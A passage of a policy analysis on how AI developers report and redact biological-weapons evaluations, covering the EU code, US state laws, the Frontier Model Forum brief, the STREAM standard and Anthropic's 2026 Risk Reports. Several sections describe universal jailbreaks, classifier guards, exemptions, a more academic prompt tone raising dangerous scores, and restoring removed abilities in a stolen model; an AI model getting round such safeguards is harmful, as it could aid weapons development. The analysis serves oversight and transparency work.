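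In the Model Report, the company has to explain why it considers the risks acceptable, describe its tests and their results, and include sample inputs and outputs. The AI Office should therefore see some of the evidence that outside critics of biological tests most often lack. In the example, it would also see the list of laboratory tasks, because signatories give it their frameworks too.

The national security exception could matter more for biology than for most subjects. If American government specialists contributed classified information to a test, an American company would have to withhold that part of the test from the AI Office, and it might be the most worrying part.

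The public gets much less under Measure 10.2, which has signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only as far as this is "necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". Signatories may remove material to keep their safety and security measures effective and to protect "sensitive commercial information". The summary of a Model Report must still give a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Signatories don't have to publish this summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a model already assessed.

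The condition for publishing is open to interpretation. The better reading is that publishing helps to assess the risk, because outside scientists often catch mistakes that a company and its regulator miss. But a company could claim that publication is never necessary, since the AI Office already has the full report and can assess the risk itself. The company decides first, and a regulator that has the full report may feel little need to overrule it.

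The EU code's grounds for removing text don't include public safety in general. A laboratory protocol written by a model could be dangerous to publish even if it reveals nothing about the company's safeguards. This gap hardly matters in practice, because a company can leave the protocol out of its summary without calling that a removal. The AI Office can compare the two versions, but the public can't see where they differ, because the code doesn't require companies to mark or explain what they remove.

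Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had all signed the code by August 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the relevant one here. Meta refused to sign. It must still comply with the AI Act, which lets the Commission request documents from any company that offers such a model, but it hasn't promised to submit a Model Report in the code's format.

It is hard to tell whether the code has led any company to publish a summary. The summary doesn't need a special label, and companies' existing model reports often contain more than a high-level description, so a company could treat its usual report as the summary. A single framework can similarly serve several laws. METR (2025) published a sample framework that draws mainly on the EU chapter and also on SB 53, but warns that it may not fully comply with either.

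### The same company under all three

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier AI by having developers implement and publish safety frameworks. There is no such consensus on who should see the unpublished material. According to Dunne (2026), the three state laws appear to be a coordinated set, in which California's covers transparency, New York's adds an oversight office and Illinois's adds audits. Even together, the laws give no state official a routine right to read the biological results that developers redact.

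An American company that has signed the EU code may therefore have to give regulators in Brussels a fuller account of its biological tests than it must give any American state. US officials could still get the same information through voluntary arrangements with the company.

| | New York, as amended | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public version | Detailed framework; summaries of risk assessments | Framework; summaries of risk assessments; redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where necessary to assess or reduce risk |
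| Permitted removals | Same grounds as SB 53 | Same grounds as SB 53 | Material that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information |
| Must the developer explain removals? | Yes, as far as safe | Yes, as far as safe | No |
| Who can see the fuller text? | No official by right, unless a new rule requires it | The auditor; officials get a redacted audit report | The AI Office, except where national security law forbids it |
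| Start | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028, for frameworks and audits | August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for these models began |

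## Two standards for reporting biological tests in public

SB 53 and the state laws modeled on it let developers redact information when public safety requires it, but they don't specify which details of a biological test are dangerous. Two voluntary documents from 2025 try to. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, published a brief on March 18 that sorts details by who should see them. In August, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a standard that lists what a reader needs to judge a test. SB 53 encourages developers to match industry best practice, and these two documents are the obvious places to look for it on biological tests.

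### Three tiers of disclosure

The brief's public tier covers the question a test is meant to answer, the field of biology, the general design, the models tested, the participants' backgrounds, the main findings and the limitations. Developers should also publish one example question, after removing anything hazardous, such as the name of a virus. If a benchmark is already public, they should publish their methods and results on it in full.

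The middle tier is for "trusted networks", which include government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers and key vendors. These groups can see detailed methods and interpretation of the results, and fully specified threat models (accounts of who might attack, with what and how). They can also learn how the developer got the best performance out of the model, for instance by giving it extra software.

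The private tier is for the developer and others who have to act on the information, sometimes including government agencies. It covers ways to exploit a specific model, training data that made a model better at biology, and private datasets. A developer could share a vulnerability more widely after fixing it, or after a set time such as 12 months. Governments can receive information in both restricted tiers, but the brief doesn't commit any developer to telling them anything.

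The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to share a detail more widely only when they are highly confident that it won't create an information hazard or an attention hazard. The concern about attention explains some advice that would otherwise look excessive, such as letting developers withhold which branch of biology a test covered. If a model did surprisingly well in an obscure area, naming the area could send attackers there. But almost any detail about misuse could draw attention to something, and outsiders can't check a developer's claim that a particular detail would do so.

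Eight of the brief's 18 categories of information can change tier depending on the results. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer may publish little more than an overall risk level. If the developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability, some experts think it should publish more than usual, because outsiders need to check the claim and low scores on the tests reveal little that attackers could use. This approach is reasonable, but it means readers learn least about the most dangerous models. A sudden drop in detail would also reveal to everyone, including attackers, that the developer had found a dangerous capability.

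The brief is, by its own description, preliminary thinking from across the group's member firms, and its title still contained the word "preliminary" in August 2026. Its advice is general rather than absolute, and according to a footnote, people may disagree about the sorting. Experts disagreed about elicitation, the methods a tester uses to draw out a model's full ability. Many wanted developers to publish those methods, but there wasn't enough consensus, so the methods went into the middle tier.

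Developers have left out some of the information that even this cautious brief recommends making public. Its public tier includes enough detail about how results are calculated for readers to assess them critically. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, published two months after the brief, didn't give the range of possible scores on its uplift trial. The Frontier Model Forum wants the detailed methods of uplift trials kept private or within trusted networks, but that restriction would hardly cover a score range.

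### One test, sorted by tier

Claude Mythos 5.1 fully succeeded on the DNA screening task for one pathogen out of ten. The task is a good test of the tiers because it mixes harmless details with very dangerous ones. The brief doesn't discuss it, but the details would probably fall into the brief's categories as follows.

| Detail | Tier |
|---|---|
| What the task tests and how many pathogens it includes | Public |
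| The model's name | Public, especially if the model is already available |
| A sample task without the pathogen's name | Public |
| The number of pathogens for which the model succeeded | Public, unless the finding is itself dangerous |
| The prompts and software the model had | Trusted networks |
| Which criteria it failed for each pathogen | Trusted networks |
| The pathogen for which it succeeded | Trusted networks or private |
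| The successful design | Private |
| A way to get the design out of the released model | Private, at least until fixed |

The number of successes is the hardest detail to classify as safe or unsafe to publish. An attacker could learn from it that the task is sometimes possible, but that is of little use without the pathogen or the design, so Anthropic's decision to publish it seems right.

Measuring how often Anthropic's automatic grader passes designs that wouldn't work requires seeing the designs, which belong in the private tier. But a developer could have virologists check a sample and publish how often they disagreed with the grader, without revealing any DNA sequence. The brief doesn't specifically ask for that rate, but STREAM does.

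### What STREAM requires

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. It covers chemical and biological benchmarks, including agentic tasks. For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum requirement and a whole point for meeting a fuller one. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every applicable criterion.

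The three criteria on threat relevance connect the test to a danger. A report must identify the kind of attacker, the kind of weapon and the capability that worry the developer. Readers need this to judge whether the test is relevant, because a test of basic laboratory advice for beginners reveals little about whether a model could help a virologist make something new. The report must also state which scores would show that the model has or lacks the capability, and whether the developer chose them before running the test. A developer that picks its cutoff afterward can pick one that its model passes. Finally, the report must include an example question with an answer.

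Nine criteria cover how the developer built and graded the test, including the number of questions, the answer format, who wrote the answer key and how well graders agreed with each other. These details can change what a score means. A model that guesses at random gets 20% on a multiple-choice test with five options and close to nothing on an open-ended one. If another AI model did the grading, the report must identify it and disclose whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts or another automatic grader. Automatic graders can be biased, and some have favored models from their own family.

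The three elicitation criteria help readers tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because the testers did not try hard enough to elicit it. A report must state which version the developer tested, which safeguards were on, and what prompts, tools and computing limits the developer used. It should also disclose how much refusals affected the results. SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two of its biology tests. Counting those refusals as wrong answers would greatly understate the models' abilities, and an attacker might find a way around the refusals.

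Three more criteria cover the model's performance. STREAM favors reporting the best result as well as the average, because an attacker can ask many times and may need only one good answer, though this helps less if the attacker can't recognize it. A report also needs a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and the results under different conditions, such as with and without safeguards. Without these, a reader can't tell a real improvement from luck, or spot a developer that reported only its most reassuring run.

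The five criteria on baselines concern what readers should compare the score with. If people took the test, the report must describe their qualifications and scores, how long they had and whether they could use the internet. Experts who are rushed or poorly paid may do badly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. If no people took the test, the developer has to explain why and offer another comparison. Comparing a model only with its predecessors is risky, because each new model may look like a small step up from the last even after the models have become dangerous.

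The final five criteria cover interpretation. The developer must explain how the evidence led to its conclusion and what results would have changed that conclusion. It must also predict how the model's abilities might soon improve, describe any serious disagreements, and disclose how long staff had to consider the results before release. Some companies have allowed only hours or days, and publishing that figure seems unlikely to help anyone make a weapon.

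STREAM grades the report and not the model, so a developer could get full marks for an honest description of poor tests. It also counts only what appears in a single document, so Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 report would lose points for sending readers to earlier public reports for descriptions of its tests. Developers change tests between models, and a reader who has to piece together several reports can easily miss a change, which is a reason for the rule even if it seems harsh.

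The biggest limitation is that version 1 doesn't fully cover uplift trials or expert red teaming, which often provide the most important evidence. For uplift trials, McCaslin and colleagues give only preliminary advice, such as reporting how participants were recruited, how much AI training they had and whether the model's safeguards were on. Version 1 was still the latest version in October 2025.

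### How STREAM handles sensitive details

Developers don't have to publish anything they believe would create a meaningful national security risk or reveal proprietary methods. STREAM's examples of hazardous information include details of how to acquire a chemical or biological weapon, how to complete a critical step in an attack, and little-known facts about specific pathogens.

STREAM relies on marked redaction for sample questions. Its invented sample blacks out the pathogen and the trait the model has to change, but leaves the structure of the question visible. Labels in the sample answer give the number of missing laboratory steps and their approximate length. A reader can see that the test demands a long and detailed plan without being able to carry it out.

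A developer can leave other sensitive details out of the report without lowering the score if it states in the report that it gave them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party attests to the relevant point. For example, a developer could keep its methods for defeating safeguards secret while an institute confirms that the methods were good enough for a serious test.

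Readers then learn what kind of detail is missing and who has seen it. STREAM takes the same approach when whole tests are withheld. In one of its sample answers, a fictional developer discloses that it assessed 12 threat scenarios too hazardous to describe and explains how much they contributed to its conclusion.

The developer still decides what is sensitive, though, and STREAM doesn't require the independent party to agree that the omission was necessary. An institute could confirm that a test was rigorous and still believe the developer should have published far more about it.

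### Scoring three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three model reports: OpenAI's on o3 (April 16), Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 (May 22) and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 27). All three reports came out before STREAM, so their low scores don't mean that any developer ignored it.

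They were also among the most detailed reports available. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a coarser comparison from July of that year, rated the detail on biological and chemical tests as high for Anthropic and moderate for Google DeepMind, and found no such tests for DeepSeek's R1. The results below therefore probably make the industry look better than it was at the time.

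Two of the three analysts usually scored each benchmark independently, and then all three met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. Only one analyst did the initial scoring for Gemini. Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered objections before finalizing them. All three analysts also helped write STREAM, so they knew what the criteria meant but weren't neutral about whether they were the right criteria. They admit that reasonable people could score some items differently.

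They counted 23 criteria instead of 28, apparently because some of STREAM's criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading. Eight of the 23 were fully met by at least one of the three reports for at least one test, another eight were met only partially, and the other seven were not met by any report. A developer that copied the best practice from all three reports would therefore still have fallen well short of the standard.

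Reporting on individual tests was worse. OpenAI at least partially met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions it developed with Gryphon Scientific. The long-form questions needed fuller reporting, because readers can look up ProtocolQA elsewhere but depend much more on OpenAI for information about its own test. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

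The table lists the main gaps that Reed and colleagues describe. The last column is a judgment about whether publishing the detail could help an attacker.

| Detail | What the three reports did | Could hazard explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Example question and answer | None gave one | Partly, but redaction would usually solve it |
| Full account of elicitation | None gave one | Partly |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | None specified them concretely | Hardly |
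| Human expert scores on the VCT | OpenAI and Anthropic gave them; Google DeepMind didn't | No |
| Confidence intervals on the VCT | Google DeepMind gave them; OpenAI and Anthropic didn't | No |
| Effect of using an easier version of the VCT | OpenAI named the version but not its effect | No |

### Gaps that hazard doesn't explain

The VCT is the best evidence that developers left out details for reasons other than hazard, because all three used a version of it. OpenAI and Anthropic published human scores on the test, and Google DeepMind published confidence intervals, which they shouldn't have done if those details were dangerous. It is much more likely that nobody thought them dangerous and each developer followed its own reporting habits.

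Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and found it somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published papers. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests, and the scores on the other three were plausibly too close to show which did better. The comparison isn't perfect, since the experts took a harder version of the VCT, but it gives a reader far more reason to worry than Google DeepMind's chart did. The expert scores were already public, so leaving them out can't have protected anyone.

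OpenAI's choice of format also hid o3's improvement over the older o1. Both models scored 59% on the version of the VCT with a single correct answer, so o3 appeared to be no better at troubleshooting virology experiments. SecureBio later tested both on its recommended version, which requires selecting every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio hadn't published that recommendation when OpenAI released its report, so it's hard to blame OpenAI for the choice, but OpenAI could still have warned readers that the easier version might not distinguish between strong models. OpenAI did clearly explain a change it made to ProtocolQA.

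Danger is a better reason for withholding example questions. Anthropic's report included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and some could well be too dangerous to print. But without an example, readers couldn't tell whether the questions required simple facts or complicated plans. OpenAI had published redacted examples from an earlier biological study in 2024, so the problem was solvable. Test contamination is also a weak reason, because a developer could publish one question and stop using it.

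The case for secrecy is strongest for elicitation methods. A prompt that gets a model past its safeguards would directly help an attacker, and a technique that raises scores generally may be commercially valuable. Those reasons don't justify withholding how many hours the testers spent, whether the model could search the web or how long it had to answer.

It is hard to argue that disclosing what results would have changed a developer's conclusion is hazardous. Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks but not how they would combine into a higher risk level, while OpenAI kept its indicative thresholds internal. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* points out that OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats without saying how it had reached that view or what would change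 it.

More likely, developers want room for judgment. That can be legitimate, because the tests are imperfect and a fixed rule could lead to an unreasonable conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a developer publishes in advance an indicative set of results that would worry it, but can change its mind if it explains why. This would burden developers very little. In November 2026, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 gave no clear cutoff, which suggests that the problem remains.

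### Work since the 2025 comparison

Nobody appears to have scored later model reports with STREAM, although Reed and colleagues recommended doing so and thought reporting had become more detailed over time. The project would be useful and need few resources, since anyone can download the reports and the scoring rules.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first in risk assessment because it runs a broader set of evaluations and works with outside testers in varied ways. A company could earn that ranking and still publish too little about each test for a reader to judge it.

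Governments have worked on more general guidance. NIST, the US standards agency, took comments until March 31, 2026, on draft practices for automated benchmarks of language models. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, recommends that evaluators document their metrics, datasets and protocols. That is good advice for most tests, but it doesn't specify how much of a hazardous biological dataset an evaluator should describe.

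The closest thing to a successor is a biological reporting template that an international group is planning. The nonprofit NTI and the Chinese organization Concordia AI convene the group, with technical input from SecureBio, according to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026). Its members come from organizations that develop or run biological evaluations in China, the EU, the UK and the US. The template would have fields for the system tested, the procedure, the results, the uncertainty and the decision the results are supposed to inform.

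The group also wants to work out when two results are comparable. For example, NTI notes that setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max" can change its score, and that evaluators don't always report the setting. So two evaluators could publish different scores for what looks like the same model on the same test.

Participants may discuss only information that is already lawfully public, and they can't share exact prompts, unpublished questions or ways around safeguards. These rules make sense for a group that spans rival countries, but they also mean it can't act as one of the trusted networks described in the industry brief. Members can use the group to compare what developers have published, but not to find out what a developer left out.

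### Where the two documents agree and conflict

Despite their different starting points, the brief and STREAM both call for a developer to publish what a test measures, which model took it, the main scores, the performance and expertise of any human participants, the test's limitations and one example question with the hazardous parts removed. Neither requires a developer to publish a whole private benchmark, and STREAM cites the Frontier Model Forum's brief on what may be too sensitive to publish. A developer that leaves out any of the details that both call for should have to explain what is unusual about its case.

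STREAM and the brief conflict over how much to publish about elicitation. STREAM's full requirements include computing limits, sampling settings and, if possible, sample prompts. The brief would make public only an estimate of the effort involved or the general principles, and restrict the rest to trusted networks. A developer can often satisfy both by giving the sensitive details to an independent institute and publishing the institute's attestation.

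The conflict over interpretation is harder to resolve. The Frontier Model Forum would publish a general risk level but share the detailed reasoning behind it mostly within trusted networks. STREAM treats that reasoning as one of the main things a public report should contain. Some of the reasoning is hazardous to publish. If a developer says it isn't worried because its model still can't help with a particular laboratory step, it tells attackers which step to work on. But STREAM's default is better, because a developer can usually explain how much weight it gave each test without naming the step, and outsiders can't check a risk level published without any reasoning.

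STREAM looks too permissive about disclosing how testers got a model's best score. In its invented example of good reporting, the best run came after testers gave the prompt a more academic tone, and the extra correct answers were mostly in the two most worrying subjects. In a real report, these details would hint at how to get dangerous answers. The brief would rightly keep them private if they amounted to an exploitable vulnerability. The developer could publish the best score without explaining how testers got it.

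The two standards also differ on whether readers should know that something is missing. STREAM gives a developer credit for a sensitive omission only if the developer discloses it and an outsider attests to the relevant point. The brief tells developers which details to move out of the public tier but doesn't tell them to disclose the removal. A developer could follow the brief and publish a report with no visible gaps, even if half the evidence was in the other two tiers.

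## Anthropic's 2026 Risk Reports: the redactions in the biological chapters

Anthropic has promised to disclose every redaction in its Risk Reports, so readers can at least see where it removed something. The February 2026 report has two chapters on chemical and biological weapons. One covers individuals or small groups who use a model to obtain a known weapon, and the other covers better-funded teams who use a model to develop a new one. All the marked redactions in these chapters concern Anthropic's safeguards. The biological test results have no redactions, but they lack details that readers need to interpret them. Redaction did not hide the report's most serious error, which Anthropic didn't know about.

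### The redaction rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Section 3.5 of version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, lists legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as reasons for redacting a Risk Report. The list is explicitly not exhaustive, so Anthropic can also redact for other reasons.

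Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction in the public version. It only "aims" to justify each one briefly, and it warns that many justifications will be very high-level. SB 53 requires a justification in the documents it covers. Anthropic's policy counts contracts with third parties as part of legal compliance, so Anthropic can redact a result if a testing partner's contract forbids publishing it.

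Each report has at least three versions. At least 200 employees get the unredacted version, the rest of the regular-clearance staff get one with minimal redactions, and the public gets a third version. Anthropic evidently considers some of the material too sensitive for most of its own staff. The employees with full access are also a modest check on the public version, since they can complain internally if it leaves out too much.

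The policy counts a report as "significantly redacted" if someone who has only the public text couldn't properly judge whether Anthropic's conclusions are right. Significant redactions in a biological chapter don't by themselves oblige Anthropic to do anything, because the policy requires outside review of a significantly redacted report only when a model has also crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

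Like SB 53's redaction clause, the promise to disclose redactions doesn't clearly cover details that Anthropic never wrote into the report.

### Ten redactions and a missing appendix

Anthropic's February report has ten marked redactions in the chapter on known weapons, all in the parts that describe safeguards and assess the overall risk. The chapter on new weapons has none. Anthropic also removed an entire appendix, including its title.

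Anthropic gives its more capable models what it calls ASL-3 protections. The most important are classifier guards, AI systems that monitor a model's inputs and outputs in real time and block help with weapons. The report also discusses jailbreaks, techniques for getting around safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on almost any question in a subject, so an attacker can keep using it.

| What Anthropic redacted | What it published beside the redaction | Stated reason |
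|---|---|---|
| Text on vetting users who are exempt from the guards | Anthropic vets them manually | Public safety |
| Text on the number of exemptions | Apart from two large cases, they apply to a few hundred users | Public safety |
| Text on the bug bounty program | Rewards of up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak; more than 100 active hackers a month | Public safety |
| Text on threat intelligence | Vendors search the dark web for jailbreaks and leaked access keys | Public safety |
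| All of section 4.5.2.8 | Nothing | Public safety |
| Text on new criteria for exemptions | The criteria assess whether an organization's work could substantially increase the risk of harm | Public safety |
| One of five changes to the safeguards since May 2025 | Nothing | None |
| Text on how jailbreaks affect a model's abilities | Most appear to make the model less capable, sometimes substantially | Public safety |
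| Text on an attacker who steals a model and spreads it | Anthropic considers this unlikely | Public safety |
| One of eight ways an attacker could get sustained help | Nothing | None |
| All of appendix 7.7 | Nothing | Public safety |

Public safety is a plausible reason for most of these redactions. Someone who knew exactly how Anthropic vets exempt users could prepare a convincing application. But Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report had already disclosed the general criteria, which were an organization's legitimacy, its compliance with Anthropic's policies and its information security. The redacted text presumably goes further. Anthropic could still have repeated the public criteria next to the redaction so that readers knew what kind of detail was missing.

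Seven of the ten redactions have nearly the same footnote: "Some content redacted here for public safety considerations". Readers can't tell from this whether Anthropic removed a sentence or several pages. STREAM's invented example is much better because its labels show how much is missing.

The two unexplained redactions are the hardest to defend. One covers an item in a list of changes to the safeguards, so readers can't tell whether that change made them stronger or weaker. The other items don't settle the question because they are mixed. Two tightened the rules for exemptions, one made the classifier guards more robust and cheaper, and one lowered the priority of offline monitoring, which searches for misuse after the fact. Anthropic could have said whether the redacted change was an improvement without describing it.

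The other unexplained redaction removes a route by which an attacker might get help. Anthropic gives its opinion of how likely the other routes are. For example, it calls it "unlikely, though not implausible" that an attacker would get help by exploiting a trusted user's exemption. It says only that the redacted route is less likely than the use of a publicly known jailbreak. Anthropic could have safely published a more specific estimate, and doing so would have helped readers.

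### Which parts of the argument readers can check

Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". It argued that making a biological weapon takes months, so an attacker without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or longer. The most likely way to get them would be a public universal jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities intact. Anthropic hadn't learned of any public universal jailbreak since launching its upgraded safeguards in May 2025. It had found some privately, through its bug bounty and outside testers, but most seemed to make the model worse at answering.

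The redaction about jailbreaks therefore matters more than the others. The claim that jailbreaks degrade the model is an important part of the argument, and Anthropic concedes that it rests on "limited testing". Readers don't learn how many jailbreaks Anthropic tested or how much worse the answers became. Anthropic should keep secret which jailbreaks preserve a model's abilities, because that would help an attacker, but publishing the number it tested seems harmless.

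The chapter also omits some information without marking the gap. Anthropic admits that it took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks it found privately, but doesn't say how long it took. The chapter doesn't give the share of dangerous requests that the classifier guards catch. One of the two large exemptions belongs to an unnamed "major life sciences company", which can exempt up to 10,000 users. Leaving out the company's name has the same effect as blacking it out, but a count of redactions would miss it.

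Anthropic doesn't seem to have used redaction mainly to avoid embarrassment, because it disclosed facts about Claude Gov that a company trying to look good would have been tempted to redact. The second large exemption is for Claude Gov, a version for US government users with security clearances. Anthropic discloses that millions of people have such clearances, that it is willing to provide this version without classifier guards to as many of them as it has capacity for, and that it doesn't currently monitor how they use it.

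### An uplift trial with a threshold inside its margin

Anthropic summarizes its tests for known weapons in a table that compares Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, with Claude Sonnet 4, the most capable model it kept under the lighter ASL-2 protections. The table has no redactions, but its first row still leaves out much of what a reader needs to know.

The row is for an uplift trial in which participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had Claude with its safeguards removed, while the control group could use the internet but not Claude. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans using a detailed rubric. The control group scored 25% and the group with Claude 63% ± 13%, which Anthropic reports as 2.53 times the control score. Anthropic's threshold for ASL-3 protections was 2.8 times.

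With a control score of 25%, that threshold corresponds to a score of 70%. (Ho and Berg criticized a different threshold, the fivefold one for "significant additional risk".) The average score was below 70%, but the published range runs from 50% to 76%, so the published figures don't show that the model was below the threshold.

The table doesn't explain what "± 13%" means, and how worried a reader should be depends on the answer. It could be a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true average in about 95% of repeated trials. It could also be the standard error, which is typically about half as wide, or the standard deviation, which measures how much individual participants differed. If it is the standard deviation, the number of participants also matters, and the table doesn't give it. The group sizes below are invented to show the effect.

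| What "± 13%" might mean | 95% range for the true average | Could the true average be 70%? |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | 50% to 76% | Yes |
| Standard error | About 38% to 88% | Yes, easily |
| Standard deviation, 10 participants | About 54% to 72% | Yes, barely |
| Standard deviation, 40 participants | About 59% to 67% | Probably not |

The control score is also uncertain, but the table gives no range for it. If the control group's true average were 22.5% instead of 25%, a score of 63% would exactly meet the threshold. A difference of 2.5 points could easily arise by chance in a small group.

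The rubric could matter even more, because easy points that both groups earn lower the ratio between their scores. Suppose the rubric had 100 points, and Deloitte had added 25 more for basic facts that every participant knew. The control group would then have scored 40% (50 out of 125) and the group with Claude about 70% (88 out of 125). The uplift would have fallen from about 2.5 times to less than 1.8 times, although nobody's plan had changed. Without knowing what earns points, a reader can't tell whether 2.8 times is a cautious threshold or a lax one.

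The table also notes that all participants "hit critical failures", which is reassuring if it means that none of the plans would have worked. But it doesn't indicate whether the plans were hopeless or one correction away from working. It also doesn't describe the participants, and the same score could imply very different risks depending on whether a plan came from a complete novice or someone with a biology degree.

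The February report refers readers to Anthropic's May 2025 model report for Claude 4, but that doesn't give them the rubric, which, as Ho and Berg pointed out, Anthropic hadn't published. Even if the full rubric is too hazardous to release, Anthropic could publish how many points each broad stage was worth and how the graders treated critical failures. It could also publish the number of participants and the meaning of "±", which would not help an attacker.

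Anthropic handled the ambiguity about Opus 4 well. It applied ASL-3 protections because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them, even though the average was below the threshold. The result mattered more for Sonnet 4, which got only the lighter protections. People using Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%, or 1.70 times the control score. Even if "±" means the standard error, a range of two standard errors stops at about 64%, and the control group's true average would have to be as low as 15% for a score of 42% to meet the threshold. Whatever one thinks of the rubric, a reader can be fairly confident that Sonnet 4 fell short of the threshold.

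### Results from other models

The 63% score in the Opus 4.6 column comes from a trial of Opus 4. Anthropic didn't run the trial on Opus 4.6 and says so in the table. It saves these expensive trials for models below the frontier, where the choice between ASL-2 and ASL-3 protections is still open. That is a sensible way to choose protections, but it means the report has no uplift result of this kind for Anthropic's most capable model. Opus 4.6 probably helps more than Opus 4 did, so 2.53 times is likely an underestimate of its uplift.

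Other entries in the column also come from different models. The expert red teaming was on Opus 4, and the score of 0.89 on one of the long virology tasks is from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did better on it than Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports the highest score of any other model when that model did better or when Anthropic hadn't run the test on the model in question. This is a cautious way to assess risk, but a reader who wants to follow one model's progress has to check the small print in every cell to see which model was tested.

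Under the rule, the 0.76 in the Sonnet 4 column for the same virology task is Claude Haiku 4.5's score. It is closer to the task's threshold of 0.8, and Haiku 4.5 also has only the lighter protections. The score is the highest of five attempts, which makes the test fairly demanding, but the table doesn't show how much the attempts varied or why a small shortfall should be reassuring.

Anthropic acknowledges that these tests leave significant uncertainty about how much risk Opus 4 and its successors pose, partly because experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters in making a weapon. Its rating of "very low" therefore depended heavily on the safeguards working.

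### No redactions in the chapter on new weapons

The chapter on new weapons deals with potentially worse disasters but has no marked redactions. There was most likely little to redact, because Anthropic had no safeguards aimed specifically at this threat and summarized each test in a few lines.

Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 on a set of questions about creative engineering of harmless biological agents, while people with PhDs scored 0.14. It passed the upper threshold on three of six computational biology tasks and the lower threshold on all six. Anthropic doesn't identify the three tasks or give the thresholds. Naming the tasks might point attackers to the model's strengths, but readers can't tell whether Anthropic left out the names for that reason or to save space.

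The most reassuring result came from a trial in which PhD-level experts tried to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Their protocols had an average of 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic had decided that an average of 1.8 or more would rule out the level of danger it was testing for. As with the other trial, the summary leaves out the number of experts and the spread of their results. These omissions matter much less here because the average was about three times the cutoff.

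A trial on new biological workflows is harder to assess. No example worried all the experts, but some examples worried some of them. That could mean that one expert in ten had minor concerns or that half of them were alarmed.

Anthropic also discloses that it removed some material from the training data to make the model less dangerous, and that this somewhat reduced the model's abilities. A sophisticated attacker who stole the model might be able to restore those abilities with further training. The published scores could therefore understate what the model could do for such an attacker, and Anthropic does not estimate by how much.

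Anthropic rated the risk in this chapter as low "but with substantial uncertainty". A reader can follow the reasoning but can check very little of it, because the summary is so short.

### What changed by August

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026. It lists "Redaction scope and transparency" among the changes to its policy since February, so the redaction rules in version 3.4 differ somewhat from those for the first report. The new rules would still allow an unexplained "[redacted]", because Anthropic promises only to disclose redactions and aim to justify them.

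The August report includes an unusual check on its redactions, though in the chapter on misaligned AI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The model's 24-minute review criticized the complete removal of one incident and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract version. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair.

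An abstract description would also have worked well for the attack route that Anthropic blacked out in February. It is good that Anthropic published the complaint, but a review by the company's own product is no substitute for one by a person with no stake in the result. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an outside review carried out for METR, didn't cover the biological chapters.

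The biggest change in the rules for biology was a new threshold for novel weapons. In February, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. A model now has to "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose skills are the main obstacle to such weapons, which means letting a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

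According to The Next Web's account of the August report, Anthropic believes its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but don't meet the new threshold. They might well have met the threshold as worded in February. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers models replacing experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that. A model could, for example, make many moderately skilled teams more dangerous without replacing a top specialist.

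The new threshold is stricter in one respect, because it includes weapons with effects comparable to those of COVID-19, while the old one required far greater damage. The change still looks like a loosening overall, since replacing a world-leading expert takes much more than significantly helping a team.

The threshold also affects what Anthropic tells governments. For models that reach it, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying paths to a new weapon, recommend ways to detect and respond to them early, and share the results with policymakers. It doesn't promise to publish any of this, which is reasonable because a list of those paths would be a clear information hazard. The plan takes effect at the threshold, so raising the threshold may delay the briefings, though Anthropic remains free to brief officials earlier.

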